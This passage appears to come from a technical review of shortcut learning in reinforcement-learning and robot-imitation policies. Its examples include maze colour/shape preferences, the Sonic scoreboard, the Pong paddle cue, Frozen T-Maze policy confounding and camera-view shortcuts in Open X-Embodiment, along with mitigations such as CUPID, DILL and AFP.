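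On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but the balance depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence of the training colours, and agents trained on black goals relied on shape.

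Agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Brown and Young found the same pattern across all the two-stage agents without distractors. To measure the preference for a colour or shape, they compared agents whose first goal had it with agents whose first goal had a different one. Agents that had trained on more features also pursued more kinds of object.

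Agents can also keep a preference after it stops being useful. In Procgen's Heist game, locks force the agent to collect a blue key, then a green one and then a red one before it can reach a gem. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes an agent that still took the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time in a test maze without locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem.

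When two successive goals share a feature, training on the first can stop the agent from learning about the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. For some agents, the reward didn't drop when the goal changed, because they already pursued one of the new goal's features. Animal psychologists call a similar effect blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that is later added to the light. The order of the agents' goals mattered when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect otherwise.

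### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences from a description of the training goals alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. Each object becomes a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape, so a red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere. The object's value to the agent is

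v = φ · Sw,

where S is a ten-by-ten matrix that determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how far training on one feature affects the value of another. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the simulated agent pursues it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v).

For each stage of training, the method takes 100 small steps that change w in the direction that most increases

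J = p + τ h(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is the entropy, weighted by τ. Entropy is largest when p is one half, so this term discourages certainty. The slope of J with respect to p is 1 − τv, so learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, so learning stops at v = 1.43, where the simulated agent pursues its goal about 81 per cent of the time. A second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced.

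To predict an agent's choice in a test with objects a and b, the method makes the probabilities of choosing a, b or neither proportional to e^(v_a), e^(v_b) and 1. It has 57 adjustable parameters, the same for all agents: τ, a common starting value for w, and 55 entries of S. An outer loop adjusts them until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

A simplified case shows how blocking arises. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, do not affect each other, and start with a value of 0. Training on a red cross stops when the total value is 1.43, with about 0.72 each for red and cross. If the agent first trains on a red diamond, red already has a value of 0.72 when the red cross appears. The two features then share the remaining 0.72 equally, so red rises to 1.07 and cross reaches only 0.36, half its value without the first stage.

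The fitted S also accounts for the difference between the red cross and the red diamond. If w starts at zero, the formula assigns about 67 per cent of the red cross's value to its shape and 33 per cent to its colour. For the red diamond, it assigns about 44 per cent to shape and 56 per cent to colour. The same model therefore produces an agent that follows shape when the goal is a red cross and colour when it is a red diamond.

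Brown and Young compared the method with several alternatives. The table gives the prediction error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Model | All agents | Held-out training histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
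| Same, but without effects between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model's error is barely higher on training histories that were not used to fit it, and a model fitted only to one-stage agents still predicts two-stage agents fairly well. A model with a separate score for every object and every agent, 7,152 numbers, would still have an error of 0.092 on the full data. The method therefore covers nearly four fifths of the distance between equal guessing and this best possible result for models of its kind. Leaving out the first stage worsens the predictions much more than ignoring the order of the stages, so an agent's earlier goals matter, but their order adds little to the predictions overall.

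Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. This is a weakness given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, because the seed alone might explain a difference between two individual agents, such as the one trained on a red cross and the one trained on a red diamond. Averages over many agents are less likely to be distorted by the seed. All the agents also used the same network design and learned with PPO in the same kind of maze.

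### Colour in one study, shape in the other

Langosco and colleagues' yellow-gem test seems to show that agents prefer colour, while Brown and Young's study seems to show that they prefer shape. Part of the disagreement arises because Langosco and colleagues used only one pair of colours and one pair of shapes, whereas Brown and Young's result is an average over several cases. If Brown and Young had trained only on red diamonds, they too would have reported a preference for colour.

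The average strength of the colour features also depends on which colours are included. In the fitted model, the four training shapes have an average strength of 6.16, against 3.65 for the three training colours. Without black, which the agent could easily confuse with the walls, the colours average 4.68, and shape's lead shrinks from about 2.5 to 1.5.

The objects also differed in size. Brown and Young's always filled a cell of 16 × 16 pixels, whereas many in the original yellow-gem test were too small to have a recognisable shape, so an agent trained on those images might have had little except colour to identify the goal by. But size can't be the whole explanation, since agents also chose the gem over the red line in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, where the shapes were visible. The choice of colours may also matter. Yellow shares one channel with red and another with green, while red,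 green and blue in Brown and Young's mazes each use a single channel. The studies also used different convolutional networks. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their contributions remain conjecture.

Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to a built-in tendency of convolutional networks, and cite two studies of image classifiers. In one, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed a network an object, a second object of the same shape and a third of the same colour. The network matched the first object by shape 68 per cent of the time on one set of pictures and 97 per cent on another, although the strength of this preference varied greatly between random seeds. The network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*,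 Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) point out that far more ImageNet categories depend on shape than on colour. The preference could therefore come from the labels.

The other study, *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018), supports that reading. Feinman and Lake taught small networks names that depended only on an object's shape, and the networks then grouped new objects by shape. When the names depended on colour, the networks developed a colour preference and needed less data to do so.

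Hill and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the maze studies, because it used a convolutional network that learned from reward. Their agent had to find the object that matched a one-word instruction in a simulated room. Some words referred to colours and others to shapes. An invented word such as "dax" always went with the same object, for example a black pencil. The researchers then asked for a "dax" and offered a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words preferred the object of the matching colour. A clear preference for shape appeared only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words.

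Scimeca and colleagues found the same tendency in image classifiers. When colour, shape, size and orientation predicted the label equally well, all three of their network designs, including a convolutional one, relied mostly on colour.

These results make it unlikely that convolutional networks favour shape in general. Brown and Young's mazes gave no more reward for shape than for colour, so the labels can't explain their result either. Their crosses, rings and plus signs may have been easier to detect than their colours. The weakness of black fits this idea, but testing it would require varying how visible each colour and shape is while keeping the rest of the training the same.

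## Scoreboards, backgrounds and fixed routes as cues

Besides features of the goal itself, such as location, colour and shape, an agent can rely on something that merely changes as the task progresses, such as an on-screen clock, a passing cloud or its own position along a route it always takes. Sometimes the game produces the correlation between the cue and the right action, and sometimes the agent does by settling into a routine. A correlation that depends on the agent's routine disappears when something pushes the agent off its usual path.

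### The scoreboard in Sonic

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studied agents playing Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which a character runs through a scrolling landscape. The agents earned reward for moving forward. They trained on 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000, then played 11 new levels. Saliency maps, a type of attribution map, highlighted the scoreboard and timer at the top left of the screen, along with clouds and background textures.

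Such maps can mislead, so the researchers also trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It too reached 5,000, because the game responds to the same actions in the same way each time. An agent that repeats its moves will be in the same place whenever the timer shows the same time, so it can use the timer to decide when to jump. The clouds are similarly useful because the background scrolls backwards as the character moves forwards.

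This shows that an agent can succeed in training with the scoreboard alone, but not that an agent with the full picture depends on it. Song and colleagues therefore covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Mean reward on the new levels rose by about 10 per cent, from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains are probably real. But the agents still earned only about a quarter of their training reward, so the scoreboard seems to explain only a small part of their failure on new levels. The rest may come from the clouds and textures, which were still visible, or from the difficulty of the new terrain.

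### Details that change between levels

Song and colleagues call this problem observational overfitting. Their model of it separates the state of the game, s, from the picture the agent receives. In level θ, the agent observes

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here f shows the state in the same way in every level, as the images of the character and the monsters do. The function g_θ also depends on the state, but differently in each level, as the background does, and h combines the two into one observation. The rules and rewards are the same in all levels, so a policy that uses only f does equally well everywhere, while anything a policy learns from g_θ is valid only for the training levels.

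This kind of shortcut shows up in an ordinary test on unseen levels, unlike the habit of running right in CoinRun. If an agent has learned to jump when it sees a particular cloud, that cue fails in the next level.

The simplest version of the model is a control task in which the policy just multiplies each observed value by a weight and adds up the results. With a single training level, an agent can work out the right action from f alone or from g_θ alone. Any mixture of the two is then equally good:

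action = α × (action from f) + (1 − α) × (action from g_θ).

In a new level the second term is wrong, so only α = 1 is safe, but the training reward is the same for every α. Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of the task, gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting weights) starting from random weights always leaves a gap between training and test performance. In their experiments on the full task, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant values in the observation.

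The more surprising main experimental result is that making the network deeper or wider reduced the gap. In the linear task, a network with extra layers can express only the rules that a single layer can, so the improvement must come from which of the equally good rules training finds, an effect called implicit regularisation. Larger networks also often generalised better in simulated control tasks with nonlinear policies, although the effect depended on the task and the type of network.

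Song and colleagues also tried showing convolutional networks only the g_θ part, so that the networks had to memorise each level to succeed. In the linear control task, a network with 600,000 weights memorised 30 levels but not 50. One with 622,000 memorised 2 but not 5, and one with 823,000 couldn't memorise even 2. The networks that memorised least also generalised best in CoinRun. A network with more weights is therefore not necessarily more prone to memorising irrelevant detail, but the networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't show that size itself helps.

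### Keys in the inventory display

A display can also confuse an agent by showing pictures of objects from the game. In a maze game adapted from Heist, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The keys it is carrying appear in an inventory at the top right of the screen. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes where keys were scarce, then tested it in mazes where they were plentiful. In the tests, it occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in the inventory instead of opening the remaining chests.

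Langosco and colleagues don't report how often this happened or test why. One plausible explanation is that a key-detecting convolutional filter responds to keys anywhere in the image, including the corner that shows the inventory. Later layers could learn to ignore that corner, but the agent would have had little need to in training, because it could soon use any key it found.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

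In Atari's Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore position its paddle by following the opponent's, without using the ball.

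The researchers noticed this because they had built agents, called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. SCoBots start from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, calculate relations between the objects, such as distances, and use a decision tree to choose an action. In Pong, the tree's choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

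Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the SCoBots and ordinary convolutional agents dropped to the level of random play. Attribution maps for the convolutional agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible and did not reveal the problem. When the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects, the SCoBots learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible, which shows that an agent can play by following the ball without tracking the opponent.

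Removing the paddle also makes the image unfamiliar, and a convolutional network might fail for that reason alone. A cleaner test uses a "lazy" opponent, which stays still while the ball travels towards the agent and otherwise moves normally. Everything remains visible, but the opponent's paddle no longer tracks the ball when the agent has to return it.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on agents trained with several algorithms. Pong scores range from −21 to 21. Agents trained with PPO fell from 18 to −15, and those trained with DQN, which learns a value for each action, fell from 19 to −15. But those trained with IMPALA, an actor-critic method like PPO, fell only from 9 to 6, which is within the margin of error, so the shortcut is not inevitable. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the way IMPALA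 collects and corrects its data may help, but they don't test this.

It is less clear why the other agents rely on the paddle rather than the ball. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable cue. But *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports the same flaw in a version of Pong where the network received the exact positions of the ball and both paddles, so flicker cannot be the whole explanation. Training in that study also pushed the network to use few connections, which may have led it to ignore some of its inputs.

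*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) gave an earlier hint of the problem. It compared an opponent programmed to follow the ball at all times with one that moved at random whenever the ball was travelling away from it. The study suggests that agents trained against the first opponent generalise poorly because they use its paddle as an extra cue to the ball's position.

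### Easier versions of Atari games

The lazy opponent is one of more than 224 variations on Atari games in HackAtari, a test suite that Blüml and colleagues created by altering values in the games' memory. Most of the variations are meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The table shows some of the scores before and after the change. None of the agents had trained on the altered games.

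| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: agent's character turned red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all blocks turned red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

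To check that the altered games were no harder, the researchers had about 130 people each play one of 15 games and then a variation of it. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based algorithms, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. People always played the variation second, so practice may explain some of their improvement. They also already knew what balls and cars were, while the agents learned only from the game.

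Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The scores show that the agents depended on something the variation changed, but usually don't reveal what it was. Pong is an exception, because one test removes a known cue. In Boxing, the agent may be unable to find its own character after the colour change. The PPO agents receive greyscale images, in which the new colour appears as a change in brightness.

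The failure in Kangaroo has a different cause, a badly designed reward. The player controls a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive child, but punching monkeys earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues had already found that agents stay at the bottom and punch. With no monkeys to punch, the agents score almost nothing.

Changes of colour had little effect on the SCoBots and other agents that work from lists of objects. Changes to how the game works affected them more, although the SCoBots lost less than 30 per cent of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. A list of objects leaves out irrelevant details of appearance, but it still includes the opponent's paddle unless someone removes it.

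### How a habitual route replaces memory

The correlation in Pong exists even when the agent plays at random, but the timer in Sonic predicts the character's position only if the agent keeps repeating the same moves. Suau and colleagues count the Sonic timer as an example of policy confounding. Their main demonstration is the Frozen T-Maze, the maze mentioned earlier with an upper and a lower route.

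At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then has to travel right to the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for reaching that goal, −1 for reaching the other and −0.1 for each step. The agent always observes its location, but it sees the signal only in the first cell. It also receives a record of past observations, so it can remember the signal.

Early in training, the agent wanders and may be in any cell after either signal, so it needs both the signal and its location to know where to go. It then learns the quickest routes, going up after a green signal and down after a purple one. From then on, its location is enough to choose the correct goal, and remembering the signal brings no further reward. As training continues on these two routes, the network can stop using the signal without performing worse.

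The test adds a patch of ice that makes the agent slip from one row to the other. An agent that saw green now ends up in the lower row, where it has previously been only after seeing purple. Agents trained with PPO could no longer reliably choose the correct goal. Their test performance improved at first, then declined as they committed to their usual routes. The detour was also possible in the original maze, so the agents failed in a situation they could have encountered during training.

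Suau and colleagues define policy confounding by comparing what the agent observes with what would happen if someone intervened. Let Φ(s) be the part of the situation that the agent takes into account. Its policy π confounds Φ if, for some situation s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same kind of difference appears in what happens next. The left side is the reward for action a in the situations the policy actually reaches. On the right, "do" means placing the agent in any situation that matches Φ(s), however it got there. If Φ contains only the location, reaching the green goal always pays +1 under the habitual policy. If someone places the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward may be +1 or −1.

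The problem can occur without forgetting. In another of the researchers' mazes, called Diversion, the observation always includes the agent's current row, but the best route never leaves the top row. PPO agents learned to ignore the row information and failed when a diversion sent them to the bottom row.

DQN agents did well in the altered mazes. They train on a store of past experience, which still includes episodes from before they settled on a route. When Suau and colleagues reduced the store from 100,000 steps to the latest 10,000, the DQN agents began to fail in the Frozen T-Maze as well. Random actions can also help by taking agents off their usual routes. Replacing 20 per cent of a PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze but was not enough in a third maze, Key2Door, where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door.

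### Giving more weight to rare cases

A follow-up by Suau, *Breaking Habits*, examines whether a standard part of many training algorithms can weaken these habits. The advantage of an action is its value, Q, minus the critic's estimate of the value of the situation, V. Suppose the agent takes only Φ(s) into account. The advantage is then

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where P is how often this particular situation and action occur among all those that look the same to the agent, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. The more routine a case is, the smaller the first factor, and the less it affects training.

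Suau illustrates this with a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. The agent starts near the key, so it nearly always has the key by the time it reaches location 6, next to the door. Moving right from there has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. If training uses these values directly, it strongly encourages moving right when the agent has the key but doesn't discourage it in the rare cases when the key is missing. The agent can therefore learn to move right at location 6 whether or not it has the key.

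Now suppose training uses advantages and the critic receives only the location as input. While the agent acts at random, moving right has an advantage of 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. Once the agent chooses the best action 90 per cent of the time, the figures are 0.006 and −0.994, so a single failure without the key counts more than a hundred times as much as a routine success.

In Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, PPO agents trained on advantages did well both on and off their usual routes, while those trained on raw values did well only on them. PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the earlier result. Suau's explanation is that most versions of PPO also normalise the advantages in each batch, which rescales them to a standard size and removes the benefit. When Suau turned normalisation back on in Key2Door, the agents failed. Larger batches partly helped agents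 trained on raw values, because such batches are more likely to include rare cases.

The effect depends on small samples, because with unlimited data the average update would be the same whether training used values or advantages. It also depends on estimating Q from what happens in each episode, since a network that estimated Q from the location alone would have the same limitation as the critic. Suau tested only three small mazes, all designed to produce policy confounding, and draws no conclusion about more complex environments. The method also cannot give extra weight to a case that never occurs, so it does not help in CoinRun when the coin's position is fixed.

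## Robot policies that infer the task from the camera view or background

Most large robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from a reward, so if one infers its task from the camera view, the cause is in the dataset. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines many separately recorded datasets and contains over a million robot episodes. In a simulator, they told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead.

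The spoon task comes from Bridge, one part of the collection, and the Coke task appears only in another part, RT-1. The policies probably responded to a scene that looked like RT-1 and ignored the words. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify which visual features policies trained on such a large collection rely on.

### A large dataset in small pieces

To find out why this happens, the researchers examined 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment that several well-known policies use. They took the first camera image of each episode and used pretrained vision networks to turn it into a list of numbers, or feature vector. Their diversity score for a sub-dataset is

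1 / (average of e^(−t‖x − y‖²) over pairs of images x and y),

where t sets how similar two images must be to count as near-duplicates. Every sub-dataset scored far below standard collections of photographs. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset that aims for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. The exponential magnifies such gaps, so the ranking is more informative than their size.

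Most sub-datasets also contain fewer than ten different instructions, and only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset. The instructions are still similar in meaning, because most robots pick things up, put them down, or open and close them. The images differ more clearly between sub-datasets, so the sub-datasets are easier to tell apart by their images than by their instructions.

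Some sub-datasets are themselves made up of separate pieces. In one from Berkeley, the background changed over time as people moved around the laboratory, and the tasks changed too, so the background partly predicts the task. In Language Table, the lighting changes occasionally, but this is harmless because the changes are independent of the task.

### How separate datasets create a correlation

Xing and colleagues model the problem with two equally large sub-datasets. As before, u stands for the factors that determine the right action, such as the instruction, and v for irrelevant ones, such as the camera view. Within each sub-dataset, u and v are independent. The correlation in the combined data is the normalised mutual information,

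Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where H is entropy in bits and I is the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. Ī is 0 if the variables are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Suppose the sub-datasets have no tasks and no views in common. The view then reveals which sub-dataset an episode belongs to, and nothing else about the task, so I is exactly 1 bit. The entropy of u is the average of its entropies in the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for the choice between them, and the same goes for v. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, H(u) + H(v) equals C/2 + 2, and so

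Ī = 4 / (C + 4).

If each sub-dataset has one task and one view, C = 0 and Ī = 1, so the view determines the task. If each has four equally likely tasks and four equally likely views, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C = 8 and Ī = 1/3. The view then narrows the eight tasks to four, and the policy needs the instruction to choose among them.

Variety in tasks and variety in views are interchangeable in the formula, but they have different effects. One task and 16 views in each sub-dataset also give C = 8 and Ī = 1/3, yet the view still completely determines the task. More views might make the shortcut harder for a network to learn, but it would remain just as accurate on the training data.

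A second result covers sub-datasets that overlap. Let K be the total probability of the shared tasks and views, added up over both sub-datasets, so that K is 0 with no overlap and 4 with complete overlap. Xing and colleagues give the bound

Ī ≤ (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K),

which falls to 0 when the overlap is complete. This bound can fail if a shared task or view is more common in one sub-dataset than in the other. Suppose both contain the same two tasks and the same two views. In the first, 90 per cent of episodes show task A and, independently, 90 per cent use the left camera, while in the second both figures are 10 per cent. K is 4, so the bound is 0, but Ī is actually about 0.32. Sub-datasets therefore need to share tasks and views in similar proportions, and a few shared examples are not enough.

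The researchers also analysed a simple linear model to explain why a policy might follow the image rather than the words. If training starts with all weights at zero, the first change to a factor's weight is proportional to that factor's covariance with the action. Moving the sub-datasets t times as far apart in one factor makes this change about t times as large. In Open X-Embodiment, the sub-datasets are further apart in their images than in their instructions, so the image weights would change more at first. A VLA is nonlinear and starts from pretrained weights, so the argument is only suggestive.

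### Camera angles in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They used ten tasks in which the arm has to put a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in the bowl's starting position and the matching instruction. One half of the training data combined some starting positions with one range of camera angles, and the other half combined the remaining positions with a different range. The crossed test swapped the camera ranges between the two groups of positions.

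Human judges watched a video of every test episode and scored the episode 1 if the policy clearly took the shortcut, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded. The average score is the shortcut degree, a graded version of the shortcut rate.

The researchers tested three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instruction; MiniVLA, a small VLA; and π0, a 2024 VLA pretrained on large robot datasets. When the two ranges of angles were narrow and far apart, all three policies failed every crossed test, despite π0's pretraining. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced the shortcut degree and eventually raised the success rate above zero, though the policies stopped taking the shortcut before they learned to do the right task.

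More varied starting positions helped both VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it had no instruction to show which part of the image mattered. Wider camera ranges may also have helped for a simpler reason. The test angles stayed fixed, so widening a task's training range brought it closer to that task's test angle.

Adding viewpoints helps only if they vary independently of the tasks. In another experiment, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, and MiniVLA's success in the crossed test fell to zero. If the two original viewpoints covered five tasks each, Ī was 0.46, because knowing the viewpoint only narrowed the choice to five tasks. With one viewpoint per task, Ī is 1.

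### A third object seen from both cameras

The same shortcut appeared on a real robot arm. Xing and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time, so only the instruction and the camera view distinguished the tasks. After fine-tuning on these demonstrations, π0 had a shortcut degree of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.2 in the crossed test.

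The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras. The shortcut degree fell to 0 and success rose to 0.75, although the right camera had still recorded no demonstrations with the tissue bag, and the left camera none with the snack bag. If the third object accounts for half the episodes from each camera, the view no longer determines the task, and Ī falls from 1 to 0.4. With only ten trials per condition, the exact rates are uncertain, and no control added the same number of demonstrations without showing any object from both cameras. But the drop in the shortcut degree is large and matches the theory's prediction.

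Altering existing images takes less work than recording new demonstrations. Xing and colleagues used an image generator to show each original scene from the other camera's position, which reduced the shortcut degree to 0.15 and raised success to 0.55. In a separate experiment, the left camera always filmed a banana with a yellow tablecloth, and the right camera always filmed a watermelon with a bare table. Digitally swapping the fruits between scenes cut the shortcut degree from 0.8 to about 0.25.

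In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated robot videos with new backgrounds and lighting, and found that training became unstable when these made up too much of the data. Their method chooses the share of generated videos by examining the images' features before training. They report that this improved success in unfamiliar conditions by over 54 per cent, on tasks such as picking up a toy and folding clothes.

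### The bookshelf with a coloured background

A policy can rely on the background even when the image contains all the information it needs. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) trained a diffusion policy to pull a book from a shelf with a real robot arm. The arm should pull horizontally if nothing lies on top of the book and vertically if another book does. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulling appeared more often with a white background and vertical pulling with a different colour.

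With a white background, the policy succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44 per cent). It often pulled horizontally even though another book lay on top, and the upper book fell. The policy received no instruction, so it could not have been ignoring language. The background predicted the movement only imperfectly, so a shortcut does not require a perfect correlation.

CUPID, the method that Agia and colleagues propose, looks for the demonstrations responsible. It first lets the trained policy attempt the task and gives each attempt a return R of +1 for success or −1 for failure. It then uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained network would change if one training example had more weight. The score of a demonstration is roughly

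average over attempts of R × (how much the demonstration encouraged the actions in that attempt).

A demonstration gets a low score if it made the policy more likely to take the actions seen in failed attempts. In the bookshelf task, the low-scoring demonstrations showed horizontal pulling in front of a white background. The policy retrained without them succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts.

A competing method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to tell successful situations from failed ones. It identified the stacked book, which was present whenever the policy failed, as the cause of failure and missed the white background. CUPID is also limited, because it learns from outcomes. If all the trial attempts took place where the background predicted the right movement, the shortcut would lead to success, and CUPID would have no basis for removing the demonstrations that produced it.

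### Changing the representation or the attention

Two methods from 2026 leave the demonstrations in place and change how the policy uses the image. The first, DILL, comes from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It first trains two video encoders, networks that summarise a clip as a vector. The task encoder learns to produce similar vectors for the same clip under different visual conditions, such as another camera angle or background. The domain encoder learns to produce similar vectors for different clips under the same condition. A penalty pushes the two vectors to carry separate information.

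The policy then learns to predict the task vector of the next few moments from the current image and instruction. Another penalty discourages the policy's summary of the current image from carrying the information in the domain vector. The policy chooses actions from the prediction and the summary, and does not need the encoders after training.

Kim and colleagues ran crossed tests, both in LIBERO and on a real robot, on policies whose training data paired each target colour with one camera view.

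| Policy | Shortcut degree | Success |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: ordinary VLA | 0.73 | 0 |
| LIBERO: predicts the future without separating task and domain | 0.65 | 0 |
| LIBERO: predicts the future task vector only | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| LIBERO: full DILL | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Real robot: ordinary VLA | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Real robot: uses the current task vector instead of the future one | 0 | 0.83 |
| Real robot: full DILL | 0 | 0.80 |

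A prediction target that stays the same when the view changes removed the shortcut. Predicting the future made little difference by itself, and on the real robot the current task vector worked as well as the future one. The encoders learned from clips with altered views, so the designers had to decide in advance that the camera view was irrelevant. Kim and colleagues note that the method does not address correlations with object layouts, instruction wording or demonstrators' habits.

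They also tested DILL on LIBERO tasks with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise. It averaged 69.1 per cent success, compared with 38.2 per cent for an ordinary VLA trained on the same altered images and 57.7 per cent for the best outside competitor, OpenVLA-OFT. DILL's lead came from the camera and noise tests. OpenVLA-OFT did better with new backgrounds (93.6 against 70.0 per cent) and on the unaltered tasks (95.3 against 81.6 per cent). DILL may therefore give up some performance in familiar scenes for consistency elsewhere.

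The second method, AFP, is aimed at irrelevant objects and backgrounds. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, had people mark the robot and the relevant objects in recorded videos, and trained a small network to produce such masks from an image and an instruction. The masks guide the policy's attention, which is the weight it gives to each patch of the image. During fine-tuning, the policy minimises

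L = L_action + λ ‖a − w‖²,

where L_action is the usual imitation loss, a is the share of attention on each patch, w is the mask's share for the same patch, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The image itself stays complete, and the policy runs without masks after training.

Sun and colleagues tested AFP with a VLA called π0.5 on eight simulated tasks, with three to five irrelevant objects added to the table. AFP raised average success with these distractors from 41 to 71 per cent, and success on the Kitchen task from 22 to 59 per cent. On five tasks with a real robot arm, it raised average success with distractors from 27 to 53 per cent. Success also improved slightly in familiar scenes, so AFP did not show the trade-off seen with DILL.

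These are not crossed tests, so they don't show whether the ordinary policy was following a particular cue or was merely confused by clutter. The attention maps don't show this either. The ordinary policy's attention overlapped poorly with the human masks (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1) even in familiar scenes, where the policy succeeded 83 per cent of the time. AFP raised the overlap to 0.93, but it trains the policy to increase this overlap. Directing attention to the right objects is also unlikely to remove a camera shortcut, because the objects look different from each angle.

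### Robots and cars trained by reward

There is only limited evidence of such shortcuts in robot and driving policies that learn from reward. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *Seeing is not Believing*. They built eight simulated tasks with misleading correlations, trained agents on them with SAC, an actor-critic algorithm, and then reversed the correlations. In four of the tasks, one of the two correlated features is irrelevant to what the agent has to do. The table gives the reward after the reversal, on a scale where SAC scores 1 in the training environment. RSC-SAC is the researchers' own method.

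| Task | Correlation in training | SAC | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | Green on the left, red on the right | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Wipe a table | Shape of the dirty area goes with a cube's position | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Drive by day or in the evening | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Drive near other vehicles | Slow trucks, fast motorcycles | 0.63 | 1.03 |

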